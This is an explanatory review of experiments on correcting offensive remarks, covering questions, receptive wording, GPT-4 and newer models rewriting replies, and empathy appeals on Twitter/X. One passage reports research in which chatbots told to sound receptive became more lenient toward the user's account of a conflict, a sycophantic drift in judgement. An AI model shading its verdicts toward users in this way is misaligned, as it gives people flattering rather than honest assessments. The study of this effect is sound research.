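Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, co-wrote *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* with four others. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson recalled presenting evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-wrote, all since retracted. Gino has denied any fraud and sued the three of them and Harvard.

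This led to Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors to say who had collected the data for each study they had published with her. Gino's four co-authors on *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* all answered that she was not involved in collecting the data for any of its studies. The project's organisers post such answers without checking them. Michael Yeomans, one of the four, added in November 2023 that an independent audit was under way to confirm that nobody had tampered with the data and that the results were correct.

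The paper was also published with its data and analysis code online, so other people can check the calculations. There is no specific reason to distrust the two chat experiments, and their main weakness as evidence about correction would remain even if the audit found no errors.

### Watching someone else get asked

Most people who advise asking questions hope the speaker will feel heard. In *Why Do You Feel That Way?*, Shaughnessy, Hutchens and colleagues (2025) measured this feeling and willingness to discuss politics. They showed American adults a two-minute video of two women, played by students, talking about politics. One had firm opinions and did most of the talking, while the other hinted that she disagreed but never said what she thought.

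In half of the videos, the opinionated woman asked two elaboration questions. Midway through, she said she was curious and asked, "What do you think?" At the end, she asked the quieter woman to say more about her reasons. Participants then imagined themselves as the quieter woman and rated from 0 to 6 how heard they would have felt. They also rated how likely they were to post on a political discussion board, comment on a political news story, or discuss politics with a stranger online.

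| Topic of the video | Outcome (0 to 6) | With questions | Without questions | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness (507 participants) | Feeling heard | 3.29 | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Homelessness | Intention to discuss politics | 2.47 | 2.16 | 0.17 |
| Abortion (498 participants) | Feeling heard | 2.89 | 2.37 | 0.43 |
| Abortion | Intention to discuss politics | 2.19 | 2.27 | −0.04 |

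The two questions clearly improved ratings of feeling heard, and it made no difference whether participants belonged to the party that usually shared the talkative woman's view. But when the topic was abortion, the average rating stayed just below the middle of the scale, so the questions did not make up for one person doing nearly all the talking.

The effect on intentions is doubtful. For the homelessness video, the paper gives an F value of 42.47 for intentions and 3.86 for feeling heard. F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value is stronger evidence. With two groups of equal size, F is roughly n × d² / 2, where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. This gives 253 × 0.17² / 2, or about 3.7, for intentions and about 41 for feeling heard. The paper almost certainly swaps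 the two values. If so, the effect on intentions was only borderline statistically significant, and the abortion experiment found no effect.

Shaughnessy and colleagues also report that participants who thought the quieter woman would feel heard were more inclined to discuss politics themselves. They treat this as one way that questions encourage discussion. But the study randomized only which video people saw, not how heard they thought the woman would feel, so the link may exist only because people who enjoy political talk judge other people's conversations more kindly.

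The roles also differ from those in a correction, where the person being questioned, like the colleague who complained about the manager, has already spoken. The woman who received the questions had said little, and nothing offensive, and the questions finally gave her a chance to speak.

### Does explaining a view moderate it?

People often think they understand things better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

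In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues applied the idea to political opinions. They asked Americans for their positions on policies such as a national flat tax, merit pay for teachers, and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained, step by step, how a policy would bring about its effects. Afterwards, they felt they understood the policy less well, and their positions were less extreme.

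In another experiment, some participants listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy instead of explaining how it worked, and their positions did not become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues argued that people can always find reasons, by appealing to a value or repeating something they have heard, without discovering any gap in their knowledge. In a further experiment, participants who explained how a policy worked were less likely than those who listed reasons to donate a small bonus payment to a group campaigning for their side.

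This would be a strong argument for questions, because it concerns stated opinions and, in the case of the bonus, a small behaviour. It would also affect how to word them. A colleague asked "Why do you think she got the job for being a woman?" may have several reasons ready, but may not know the steps needed to answer "How did the panel decide between them?"

The main finding has not replicated well. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two repeats of the experiment that compared explanations with reasons, with 306 and 405 people, and one repeat of the bonus experiment, with 343. People who explained a policy did feel that they understood it less well, but their positions were no more moderate and they favoured their own side as much as before. Participants who gave reasons for a position tended to hold it more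 strongly afterwards.

In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018) tested whether having people explain policies would make them less hostile to groups whose opinions differed from their own. The task again lowered people's confidence in their understanding. In the first experiment, with 296 participants, it seemed to reduce hostility only among political moderates, and this effect did not appear in a second experiment with 492.

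So asking people how something works can make them more modest about what they know, but there is little reason to expect it to change their minds. Changing someone's mind about an offensive remark is probably harder than changing it about a tax policy. The colleague may readily admit to not knowing how the panel decided and still be certain that the manager's sex determined the outcome. Asking "Why do you think that?" may only give the colleague practice in defending the remark.

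### When questions backfire

Shaughnessy and colleagues cite a warning from Van Quaquebeke and Felps (2018) that questions can backfire when the asker doesn't listen to the answer. The warning is an argument from a theory of how managers should lead, not a measured effect, but it is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose the listener asks why the colleague thinks the manager's sex was the reason, and the colleague replies that the other candidate had already run the department for a year. If the listener then says, "Well, it's still sexist," the colleague will conclude that the question was a trick. The listener would at least have been honest about their own view if they had objected immediately. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on whether listening makes people easier to persuade, but in much longer conversations.

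Someone correcting a speaker can also ask too many questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that people would like someone less if they kept asking questions and revealed nothing about themselves, although the study tested only moderate numbers of questions. They also expect rude or embarrassing questions to do harm, and they expect people to be more suspicious and defensive in competitive situations. A correction is likely to be embarrassing, and it is also competitive if both people want to win the argument. The best evidence for asking questions comes from friendly first conversations, which have neither problem.

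The accusatory question is the worst choice on most of these counts. Any answer to "Why do you resent women who get promoted?" accepts the charge, so the colleague has to dispute the question itself. It threatens the colleague's image as much as "That's sexist" does, and it adds a demand for an explanation. Even a neutrally worded question can have this effect if the speaker knows what the asker thinks of the remark. Some designers have had chatbots ask users why they said something offensive, and those users may well expect a rebuke next.

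The people the remark targeted may also hear the question differently, as Bak's advice against questioning suggests. If the new manager is in the room, a friendly request to hear more may sound to her like an invitation to debate whether she deserved the job.

A question makes most sense when the answer could change what the listener says next. If the listener doesn't know whether the colleague is joking, or whether the appointment was unfair, asking can prevent a mistaken correction. A listener who has already decided that the remark was sexist has less to gain from asking. Simply explaining what was wrong worked well in the experiments that Wood and colleagues combined, and none of the studies of questions tested whether asking first would work better.

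## Showing the speaker that their view has been understood

A corrector who says "I can see you're disappointed about the job, but I don't think that's fair to her" objects immediately while still showing the speaker empathy. The wording matters because the corrector's words and manner are the speaker's only evidence of sympathy.

Psychologists have studied wording that shows a speaker they have been understood mainly under the name "conversational receptiveness". Yeomans and colleagues examined which words and phrases make someone seem willing to engage with an opposing view.

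### Which words sound receptive

The researchers asked people online to reply to a statement they disagreed with, about either confrontations between police and minority suspects or how universities handle sexual assault accusations. Some participants wrote naturally, and others tried to sound receptive. Other people, who disagreed with the writer, then rated how receptive each reply seemed. The researchers used software to count features such as hedges and negations in the replies, and a statistical model to find which features predicted the ratings.

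The first version of the model learned from 543 replies. For a follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, the researchers retrained it on 2,860. It gives each feature a weight and adds them up:

receptiveness score = constant + sum of (weight × frequency of the feature)

| Feature | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and agreement | about +0.26 each | "I understand that…", "You're right" |
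| Hedging | +0.04 to +0.05 | "maybe", "I think" |
| Positive words | +0.03 | "great" |
| Explanatory words | −0.004 | "because", "therefore" |
| Negative words | −0.006 | "terrible" |
| Stated disagreement | −0.02 | "I don't agree" |
| Limiters | −0.05 | "just", "only", "simply" |
| Negation | −0.07 | "did not", "never" |

In *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, Gino, Minson and Yeomans advise people to avoid "because" and "therefore", which they think can sound argumentative or condescending. But the weight for explanatory words is surprisingly small, and once frequency is counted as well as weight, negation matters about a hundred times as much as explanation in the retrained model. A corrector therefore has little reason to leave out the explanation, especially since confrontations that simply explained what was wrong did well in the meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues.

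The model judges receptiveness about as well as one person does, which is not very well. When raters compared two replies, they put them in the same order as other raters about 61% of the time, and the model did equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. Software that measured politeness or positive tone reached only about 55%, so sounding receptive seems to involve more than being polite or positive.

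Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026) had a language model score the same 2,860 replies on ten features. The resulting measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for the older word-count measure. Hostility, as in "That's pathetic", lowered the score far more than any other feature. Inviting the other person to explain their view raised it most, while cross-examining them lowered it. So a sincere question can help someone who is correcting a speaker seem receptive.

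### One objection in two wordings

This reply to the colleague would score badly: "No, that's not true. You can't just say she got the job because she's a woman. That's sexist." It has three negations ("no", "not" and "can't") and a limiter ("just"), and it doesn't acknowledge the colleague's view.

A more receptive version is "I understand that you're disappointed, and you're right that the panel should explain its choice. But I think it's sexist to put that choice down to her being a woman, and I'd like us to judge her on her work." This still calls the remark sexist. It follows the four H.E.A.R. steps in *To have better disagreements, change your words* (Minson, 2023): hedge claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other view, and reframe to the positive.

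The second reply takes longer to say and commits the corrector to an opinion about the panel. Minson advises finding a broad value that both people share, without compromising on the point in dispute. A corrector who thinks the panel behaved well would need to find something else to agree with or skip that step.

### What receptive people gained

Yeomans and colleagues tested their measure on senior managers from US state and local government and nonprofit organisations. They put 238 managers into 119 pairs whose members disagreed about the death penalty, public-sector unions or police brutality, and each pair exchanged typed messages over five rounds. Partners saw managers who wrote more receptively as better teammates, advisers and representatives of their organisation. Managers' opinions of their own receptiveness did not predict how their partners saw them, so a corrector who feels tactful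 may not come across that way.

Nobody told the managers how to write, so those who wrote receptively may also have been more thoughtful or likeable in other ways. The same problem affects the study of Wikipedia, where editors argue on discussion pages about what an article should say. The researchers compared discussions that contained a personal attack with discussions about the same article, of similar length and date, that contained none. Editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to be personally attacked by someone who disagreed with them.

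This is one of the few results in this research about what the other person did rather than what they thought of the corrector, and it comes from people who were correcting each other's work. Matching discussions by article removes some differences between them, but two disputes about the same article can still differ in how much the editors already disliked each other. An editor who expects trouble may also write less receptively from the start.

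To test cause and effect, Yeomans and colleagues turned the model into a "recipe" for receptive writing. Some participants trained in the recipe for about five minutes before replying to an essay they disagreed with, while others replied in their natural style. Readers who disagreed with the writers considered the trained ones more desirable as future collaborators.

According to the original abstract, readers saw the trained writers' messages as more persuasive. In their article for a general audience, Gino and colleagues make a stronger claim, that trained writers were better at getting readers to shift their beliefs. The two outcomes differ because people can admire an argument without accepting it. The questions about data mentioned earlier concern Gino's work with other co-authors, but she was also one of this paper's five authors. It therefore helps that later experiments with new participants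 also found that readers thought better of trained writers.

### Whether the other person becomes more receptive too

Being receptive could backfire, because a speaker who hears hedges and concessions may see weakness and press the point harder. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* tested whether people respond this way or become more receptive themselves.

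They first went back to the managers' conversations. Partners' receptiveness was unrelated in the opening round, before they had read each other's messages. After that, people tended to write more receptively if their partner had done so in the round before, with a correlation of about 0.30. The less receptive member of each pair became more receptive, while the other hardly changed. The researchers took this to mean that receptive people raise others to their level. However, people with unusually low scores in one round tend to score higher in the next anyway, and receptiveness rose slightly overall, which together could produce much the same pattern.

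An experiment with 729 American liberals and conservatives gives better evidence. Each wrote a reply to someone from the other political side. Before writing, roughly half learned four ways to signal receptiveness and could win $50 if their message was among the 20 most receptive. The rest read about a newly discovered fish. Another 2,328 people, who disagreed with the writers and didn't know about the training, read and answered the messages.

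Readers rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy, reasonable, likeable and worth talking to again the writers were. Trained writers averaged 3.07 and the others 2.52, a difference of about half an SD. Readers also replied more receptively to trained writers, but this increase was only about a seventh as large as the increase that training had produced in the writers' own receptiveness. Those who read trained writers' messages also thought slightly better of other people on the writer's political side, by 0.10 SD.

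In a repeat, 1,787 readers did not have to answer, and they again liked the trained writers better, by about half an SD. Another 2,337 people read the exchanges from the main experiment and rated the people who had answered the writers. Those who had answered a trained writer also made a better impression, but only by 0.09 SD, so little of the benefit carried over to the next step in the conversation.

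Copying accounted for 45% of the change in people's answers, as when one person wrote "I think" and the other did the same. A further 38% came from responding to one receptive feature with another, such as answering a hedge with an acknowledgement. The researchers see this as a sign of a deeper change in attitude, but people could also just be returning a courtesy. A colleague who replies more gently about the new manager may still believe that she got the job because she is a woman.

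The researchers also estimated which features made readers think better of trained writers. Phrases of agreement accounted for 27% of the improvement, acknowledgement for 12%, and using fewer negative words and fewer negations for about 20% together. Hedges such as "I think" accounted for less than 5%. The split between agreement and acknowledgement is uncertain, because the paper lists "I understand" as an example of agreement and "I agree" as an example of acknowledgement, the reverse of what one would expect. The training also taught several features at once, so the experiment could not show what each would do alone. Still, hedging seems to contribute the least, and it is the feature most likely to weaken an objection.

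### Liking without extra persuasion

In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo asked supporters of the COVID-19 vaccines to make their case to people who were hesitant about them. The researchers taught some supporters to signal receptiveness and told others to be as persuasive as possible. In separate experiments, the hesitant participants read a message written for people like them, received a personal reply to their own reasons, or had a live 15-minute conversation.

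Hesitant participants found the supporters trained in receptiveness more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more interested in their views on other subjects. The trained supporters also thought better of the people they were trying to persuade. This may matter to someone who has to keep working with a colleague after correcting them.

But the trained supporters were only as persuasive as those who had focused on persuasion. This suggests that acknowledging the other side need not weaken an argument, but it doesn't support the idea that people change their minds because they feel understood. It also doesn't show how much either approach persuaded anyone. The live experiment had an untreated comparison group, but the hesitant participants in it only imagined a conversation with a supporter.

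In another experiment, researchers asked people on both sides how willing they would be to discuss vaccines with someone who disagreed. Their willingness rose by 50% when they had learned about receptiveness and imagined a partner who had learned about it too. According to Minson, they felt more confident that such a partner would listen. Participants only stated their intentions, and because they answered the same questions before and after an explanation of the technique, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A colleague who has just made an offensive remark also has no similar reason to expect the person objecting to it to listen.

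Receptive wording has a well-supported effect on liking and some effect on willingness to keep talking. The evidence on whether it changes opinions is mixed, and the later political experiments did not measure whether people changed their views on the issues. None of these experiments tested whether people later stopped making the kind of remark someone had objected to.

### Rewriting replies with language models

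Few people will go through a checklist during an argument, but software can reword a reply before the corrector sends it. (Suggesting a rewording to the speaker is closer to proposing an alternative.) In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite replies in which one Reddit user disagreed with another in a political discussion. They used six strategies: hedging, acknowledgement, agreement, asking for or restating details, pointing out shared beliefs, and expressing gratitude.

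Crowdworkers compared rewritten versions of 75 replies with the originals, on a scale from −3 (the original was much more receptive) to +3 (the rewrite was much more receptive). Rewrites that used the six strategies averaged 1.60, and did better than simple paraphrases and versions GPT-4 wrote after a general instruction to be receptive. Agreement scored highest, at 1.71, and hedging and gratitude lowest, at 1.54, but the experiment was too small to rank the strategies reliably.

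The more toxic replies gained more from rewriting than the mildest ones, as one would hope from a tool meant to help angry correctors. However, Kambhatla and colleagues had excluded the most toxic replies because GPT-4 usually could not make them receptive without changing their meaning. They acknowledge that even for milder replies, the most receptive version may not be the most faithful. GPT-4 also corrected grammar and made replies more formal, which may have improved the ratings. The judges were onlookers, and the Reddit users whose comments had prompted the replies never saw the new versions.

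Isley and colleagues studied replies closer to a correction. On a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took cases where the top commenter had answered yes, often harshly, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, to make these comments more receptive without changing the verdict. A second model classified 97.9% of the rewrites as keeping the verdict.

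In an experiment, 200 people each read five such cases and compared an original reply with a more receptive version. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale, and thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to them. Readers who agreed that the person was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions just as clearly, so the preference did not depend on sympathy for that person. Rewriting chatbots' replies raised their ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already much more receptive than the human ones.

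These readers predicted how someone else would react, and Kroeper's students mispredicted even their own reactions to a confrontation. A reader who winces at "Grow up" may underestimate how often a blunt comment persuades the person it is about.

### When acknowledgement sounds like agreement

"I understand why you think that" is a reasonable reply to an opinion about the death penalty, since people can usually see some reason for the other side. But if the colleague had called the new manager an insulting word for women, the corrector would have no argument to restate and nothing to agree with. Minson recommends hedging because it shows the corrector recognises that there may be "some people who might support your opponent's perspective". Most correctors would be very reluctant to concede this about a slur.

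Both the colleague and the woman who was the target might hear "I get where you're coming from, though I think some people may find that word hurtful" as mild approval, or as a warning about oversensitive people. This risk is plausible, but researchers do not appear to have tested it. The main experiments on receptiveness used political and policy disagreements, and Isley and colleagues left cases involving abuse out of their reader experiment.

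There is better evidence that receptiveness can affect the judgement of whoever is doing the correcting, at least when that is a chatbot. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict in two forms, as told by the user and as a neutral third-person account, and measured how often the model was more lenient towards the user in the user's own version. A score of 0.5 means that the point of view made no difference on average, and higher scores mean more leniency. The researchers also instructed the models to be more receptive. This instruction asked only for a change of manner, but the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and that of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

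The researchers largely avoided this by having each model write its judgement first and then reword it without changing the conclusion. Receptiveness still rose considerably, while the leniency scores ended at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. People might also benefit from deciding what they object to before thinking about how to soften it, though nobody has tested whether people drift in the same way as the models.

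Other listeners may also think less of the corrector for being receptive. Stafford, in *The costs of being open-minded*, describes experiments by Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler in which American adults read about John, a member of their own political party. Twitter had recommended that he follow someone from the other party. Participants thought better of John if he blocked the account than if he followed it to hear another perspective, especially if they considered the other party immoral. The result reversed when the recommended person was untypical of that party. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* adds that people admired receptiveness to the same opposing views when a member of their own party expressed them.

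Many listeners are likely to see someone who has just used a slur as immoral, so they could similarly think less of a corrector who sounds eager to understand that person. The comparison with John is imperfect because he never objected to anything, and a clear objection might prevent this judgment. As Stafford points out, the experiments also relied on simple ratings of an imaginary person about whom participants knew very little.

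A corrector can reduce the ambiguity by acknowledging what happened to the speaker without excusing the insult. "I know you worked hard for that job. Don't call her that" shows some understanding of the speaker's disappointment but rejects the word. Although the second sentence would lose points for its negation, it makes the disagreement clear.

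## Asking the speaker to consider the people they hurt

A corrector can also appeal to the speaker's empathy for the target, without addressing the speaker's own feelings, as in "Women hear that whenever they get promoted, and it hurts." The main evidence on such appeals comes from experiments on Twitter (now X), in which researchers replied to strangers who had posted racist or xenophobic messages and recorded how those strangers behaved afterwards. Most research on receptive wording relied instead on ratings of the corrector.

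### The first Twitter experiment

Hangartner and colleagues ran their experiment between November 2020 and January 2021. They searched for English-language tweets that contained slurs or xenophobic terms, then read each one to confirm that it attacked immigrants or ethnic or religious minorities. They left out tweets that might be sarcastic and accounts that probably belonged to bots or minors. The analysis covered 1,350 users. Some received one public reply within 24 hours, and the rest received none. The replies came from six accounts run by people. Each account had about 100 followers and gave no hint of its owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

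The empathy replies told senders that such language hurt the group they had attacked. The warnings mentioned the sender's friends and family instead: "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too." The humorous replies showed an animal getting in the way of something, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete their tweet (0.21 SD). Gemperli describes this as a 40% increase, which implies that about 21% of the control group deleted theirs. Over the next four weeks, the empathy group also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group, a reduction of a third (0.10 SD). Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

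These results are less certain than they sound because the researchers examined six outcomes, and the more outcomes a study has, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value for deletions was 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the p-value for new xenophobic tweets was 0.112. However, when they tested four outcomes together, empathy had a significant effect (p = 0.017), so chance is not a very good explanation for the whole pattern.

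The fall in xenophobic tweets may also mean less than it seems to, because users in the empathy group posted about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the share of their tweets that was xenophobic did not change significantly. The researchers had planned to test the share, but added the separate counts later. Some of these users may have just tweeted less for a while. This would spare the people they would have insulted, but it could also suppress harmless conversation, which Hangartner and colleagues advised later researchers to look out for.

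### Three ways to direct attention to the target

Gennaro and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then ran a larger experiment from November 2021 to January 2022. They studied 2,102 people, most of them probably in the United States, who had each sent a xenophobic tweet. This time they compared different ways of making a sender think about the tweet's target.

In traditional perspective-taking, the sender has to imagine being a member of the targeted group. In analogical perspective-taking, the corrector asks the sender to remember being attacked and to compare that with what the target feels. In perspective-getting, the corrector tells the sender what someone in the group has experienced, so the sender doesn't have to imagine it. Gennaro and colleagues classified the first experiment's empathy replies as perspective-getting. They also tested plain disapproval.

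| Strategy | Example from the experiment | A version for the colleague | Effect on deletions, compared with no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional perspective-taking | "Consider how hurtful it would be" to read the tweet as an Asian American | "Imagine being her and hearing that." | 0.125 SD |
| Analogical perspective-taking | "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" | "Remember when people said you only got in through your uncle? She'd feel like that." | 0.172 SD |
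| Perspective-getting | "My [Asian-American] friend has received Tweets like this; they hurt every time" | "My sister hears that whenever she gets promoted, and it hurts." | 0.124 SD |
| Disapproval | "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this" | "I know you're annoyed, but you shouldn't talk like that." | 0.061 SD |

In the control group, 5.1% of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who received disapproval and 8.7% of those who received any of the three perspective messages. The difference between the perspective messages and no reply was statistically significant, even after correction for the number of tests. The number of replies needed for one extra deletion is 1 divided by the difference in deletion rates:

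1 / (0.087 − 0.051) = 1 / 0.036 ≈ 28

So a volunteer would have to send about 28 perspective messages to get one more deletion than by staying silent. Given the margin of error, the true number could be between about 17 and 80. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 12.

The perspective messages did not clearly work better than disapproval. By a rough calculation, if the two approaches worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between 6.6% and 8.7% would appear about one time in six in groups of this size. The researchers compared each perspective strategy with disapproval separately and found no significant difference in deletions.

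The three strategies did not differ significantly from each other either. Gennaro and colleagues had expected perspective-getting to do best, partly because stories about other people's experiences had reduced prejudice in face-to-face canvassing. Instead, the analogical messages did slightly better on several outcomes, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers plausibly suggest that a tweet is too short to draw anyone into another person's story, whereas senders already remember being attacked themselves.

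There was no significant effect on what senders posted over the next four weeks. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of tweets in the control group and 0.3% in both the perspective groups and the disapproval group, but they were so rare that a few prolific users could have produced the difference. The researchers also counted a tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a word from their list and software rated it as probably very toxic, so they would have missed politely worded prejudice.

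Of the senders' 418 replies to the correctors, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the prejudice or attacked the corrector, and 225 were neutral. No strategy attracted noticeably more hostility than the others. Someone who tries this can expect about 14 hostile replies for every apology, although people who felt ashamed may have been less inclined to write back.

### A less successful repeat

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested prewritten replies modelled on those of Hangartner and colleagues, as well as replies written by AI. The experiment ran in June and July 2024 with 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter). Of the users who received a prewritten appeal to empathy for the target, 3.9% deleted their post, compared with 7.1% of those who received no reply. After adjustment for differences between users, the appeal lowered the chance of deletion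 by 2.6 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

| Experiment | Deletions with no reply | Change in deletions after an appeal to empathy for the target | Later hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues, 2020–21 | About 21% | +8.4 percentage points | 1.3 fewer in four weeks, not significant |
| Gennaro and colleagues, 2021–22 | 5.1% | +3.6 percentage points | No significant change in four weeks |
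| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1% | −2.6 percentage points | No significant change in two weeks |

Deletion was much more common in the first experiment partly because the researchers included tweets that senders had removed before a reply could reach them, while Gennaro and colleagues excluded such tweets. These made up 5.5% of the first sample, so they account for only some of the difference.

Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile, so users had less to fear from posting abuse. The first estimate may also have been too high, because the original empathy group had only 259 people, and small experiments that find an effect often exaggerate it. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to expect an appeal to empathy to work on X today as it seemed to in 2020.

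The prewritten warnings did better in 2024. People who received one posted 8.0 hateful messages over the next two weeks, compared with 9.1 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of twelve comparisons between a type of reply and no reply, and warnings had no consistent effect in the first experiment. It is therefore still uncertain which of the two approaches works better.

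### Why someone might delete a tweet

The simplest explanation for the deletions is that senders realised their tweet had hurt someone and regretted it. If this were common, there would probably have been more than 13 apologies and a clear fall in later xenophobic tweets. But some senders may have changed their minds without telling anyone, or regretted one tweet without giving up the prejudice behind it.

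Another possibility is that people deleted their tweets out of embarrassment, since anyone who opened the tweet could see the reply beneath it. Deleting the tweet was an easy way to end the discomfort, which would explain why deletions increased in the first two experiments without much evidence of lasting change. But the reminder that friends and family were watching should have been the most embarrassing message, and it had no consistent effect.

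An earlier experiment shows that who sends the message may matter as much as its wording. *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) studied 242 white men who had directed a racist slur at another Twitter user. Most of them received the same appeal, which reminded them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". Munger varied only the account that sent it, which had a cartoon of a white or a Black man as its profile picture and either at least 500 followers or almost none.

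Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Men who heard from it used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week, and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Munger concluded that people change their behaviour when an influential member of their own group tells them what is acceptable. If empathy for the target were enough, the sender's race and popularity should have mattered less. But each group had only about 50 men, and slur use also fell somewhat after messages from the other accounts, so it is uncertain exactly how much the accounts' effects differed.

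Munger also found that the reductions came from men who gave neither their name nor their photograph. Men who gave some identifying information used more slurs after the message from the Black account with few followers. Embarrassment doesn't easily explain this, because identifiable people have more reputation to lose. They may also have felt more need to defend themselves.

### Fewer likes from bystanders

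Senders may also respond to their audience's approval. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets in the control group, which got no reply, received an average of 1.98 likes over the four weeks. The average was 1.50 for tweets that received disapproval and 0.91 for those that received a perspective message. The difference between the perspective and control groups was significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.040) but not after it (p = 0.080).

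The researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so deletions lowered the average number of likes. The extra deletions would have lowered it by only about 4% if the deleted tweets were otherwise typical, but it fell by more than half. This suggests that some bystanders read the reply and decided not to like the tweet.

It is less clear that losing likes made anyone delete a tweet. The average tweet had fewer than two likes. The researchers also measured both likes and deletions after 28 days, so they could not tell whether likes fell before senders deleted their tweets.

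The communication researcher Joseph Walther has proposed that people post hate mainly to win approval from like-minded readers. If so, people who get fewer likes should eventually post less hate. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) tested this on 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. After a hateful post received more upvotes, its author was less likely to be hateful in the very next post, but more likely to be hateful during the following week. The paper also describes a study of Gab that found no link between likes and later toxicity, and a study of X that found more hate after likes and approving replies. All of this evidence is correlational and too mixed to show that removing likes would make people stop posting hate.

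Reaching bystanders can at least limit how far hate spreads. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. About half could receive an advertisement in which celebrities from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate. This group's hateful posts fell by 2.5% and its total posts by 4.6%, so the drop in hate may reflect less posting overall, as in the first Twitter experiment.

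The researchers also studied 400 outside accounts that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience assigned to see the advertisement, participants reposted its hateful messages 2.9% less. People outside the experiment also seemed to repost them less, perhaps because the platform showed the posts to fewer users. These results cover only the spread of hateful posts, and the people who wrote them may have continued as before.

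In *Tackling hate speech online*, an experiment with 250 adults in the UK, counterspeech had no overall effect on how bystanders intended to react to hate speech. But replies that tried to divert the conversation made them more inclined to ignore the hate. These were stated intentions, which may not match what people do when they see a real post.

### When the audience sides with the speaker

Embarrassment and lost approval can only change speakers who care about the people who disapprove. Lee reports in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* that even polite counterspeech largely failed to reduce participation in forums devoted to hate. People join such forums to find others who share their views, so an outsider's objection probably matters little to them.

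Political power can have a similar effect. Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, analysed an experiment in a country where users harassed members of the opposition, possibly on the government's behalf. A campaign group reported some of the abuse to Twitter and publicly condemned it, but the harassers carried on as before. The victims' followers responded less to the victims' posts, which the researchers attribute to fear of retaliation. When the group instead supported victims through private messages, both victims and followers appeared to become more active.

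These messages condemned the harassers without asking them to imagine the victims' feelings, so the study doesn't test empathy for the target. But it shows that a public objection can harm the person it is meant to help. If the new manager's colleagues already resent her, loudly defending her at lunch could give them another chance to discuss whether she deserved the job.

### Correcting someone in private

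The experiments on Twitter and X all used replies that other people could see. In a private conversation, the colleague has no post to delete, no likes to lose and no bystanders to impress. If people deleted tweets because others were watching, a reply like "it hurts her to hear that" may do less in private than it did online. If they deleted them because they had a change of heart, the reply should work at least as well in private, where the colleague can admit a mistake without losing face.

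The meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues found no sign that private confrontations were less effective than public ones. Most of those confrontations explained what was wrong with a remark, though, and few relied on the target's feelings. They show that an objection can work without an audience, but not whether appealing to empathy for the target makes it work better.

Researchers could test whether an appeal works differently in private by randomly assigning people to receive it as a public reply or a private message. None of these experiments did so. Ferrali and Larreguy studied private messages sent to the victims, so their results can't show how an offender responds to a private correction.

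This is a particular problem when applying the results to chatbots, since a user usually talks to a chatbot alone. A chatbot also can't truthfully say that its friend has received such messages. It could report what people in the targeted group have said about these messages, or ask the user to remember being insulted, but nobody in these experiments received either kind of appeal in a private chat.

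### Appeals to empathy and kindness towards offenders

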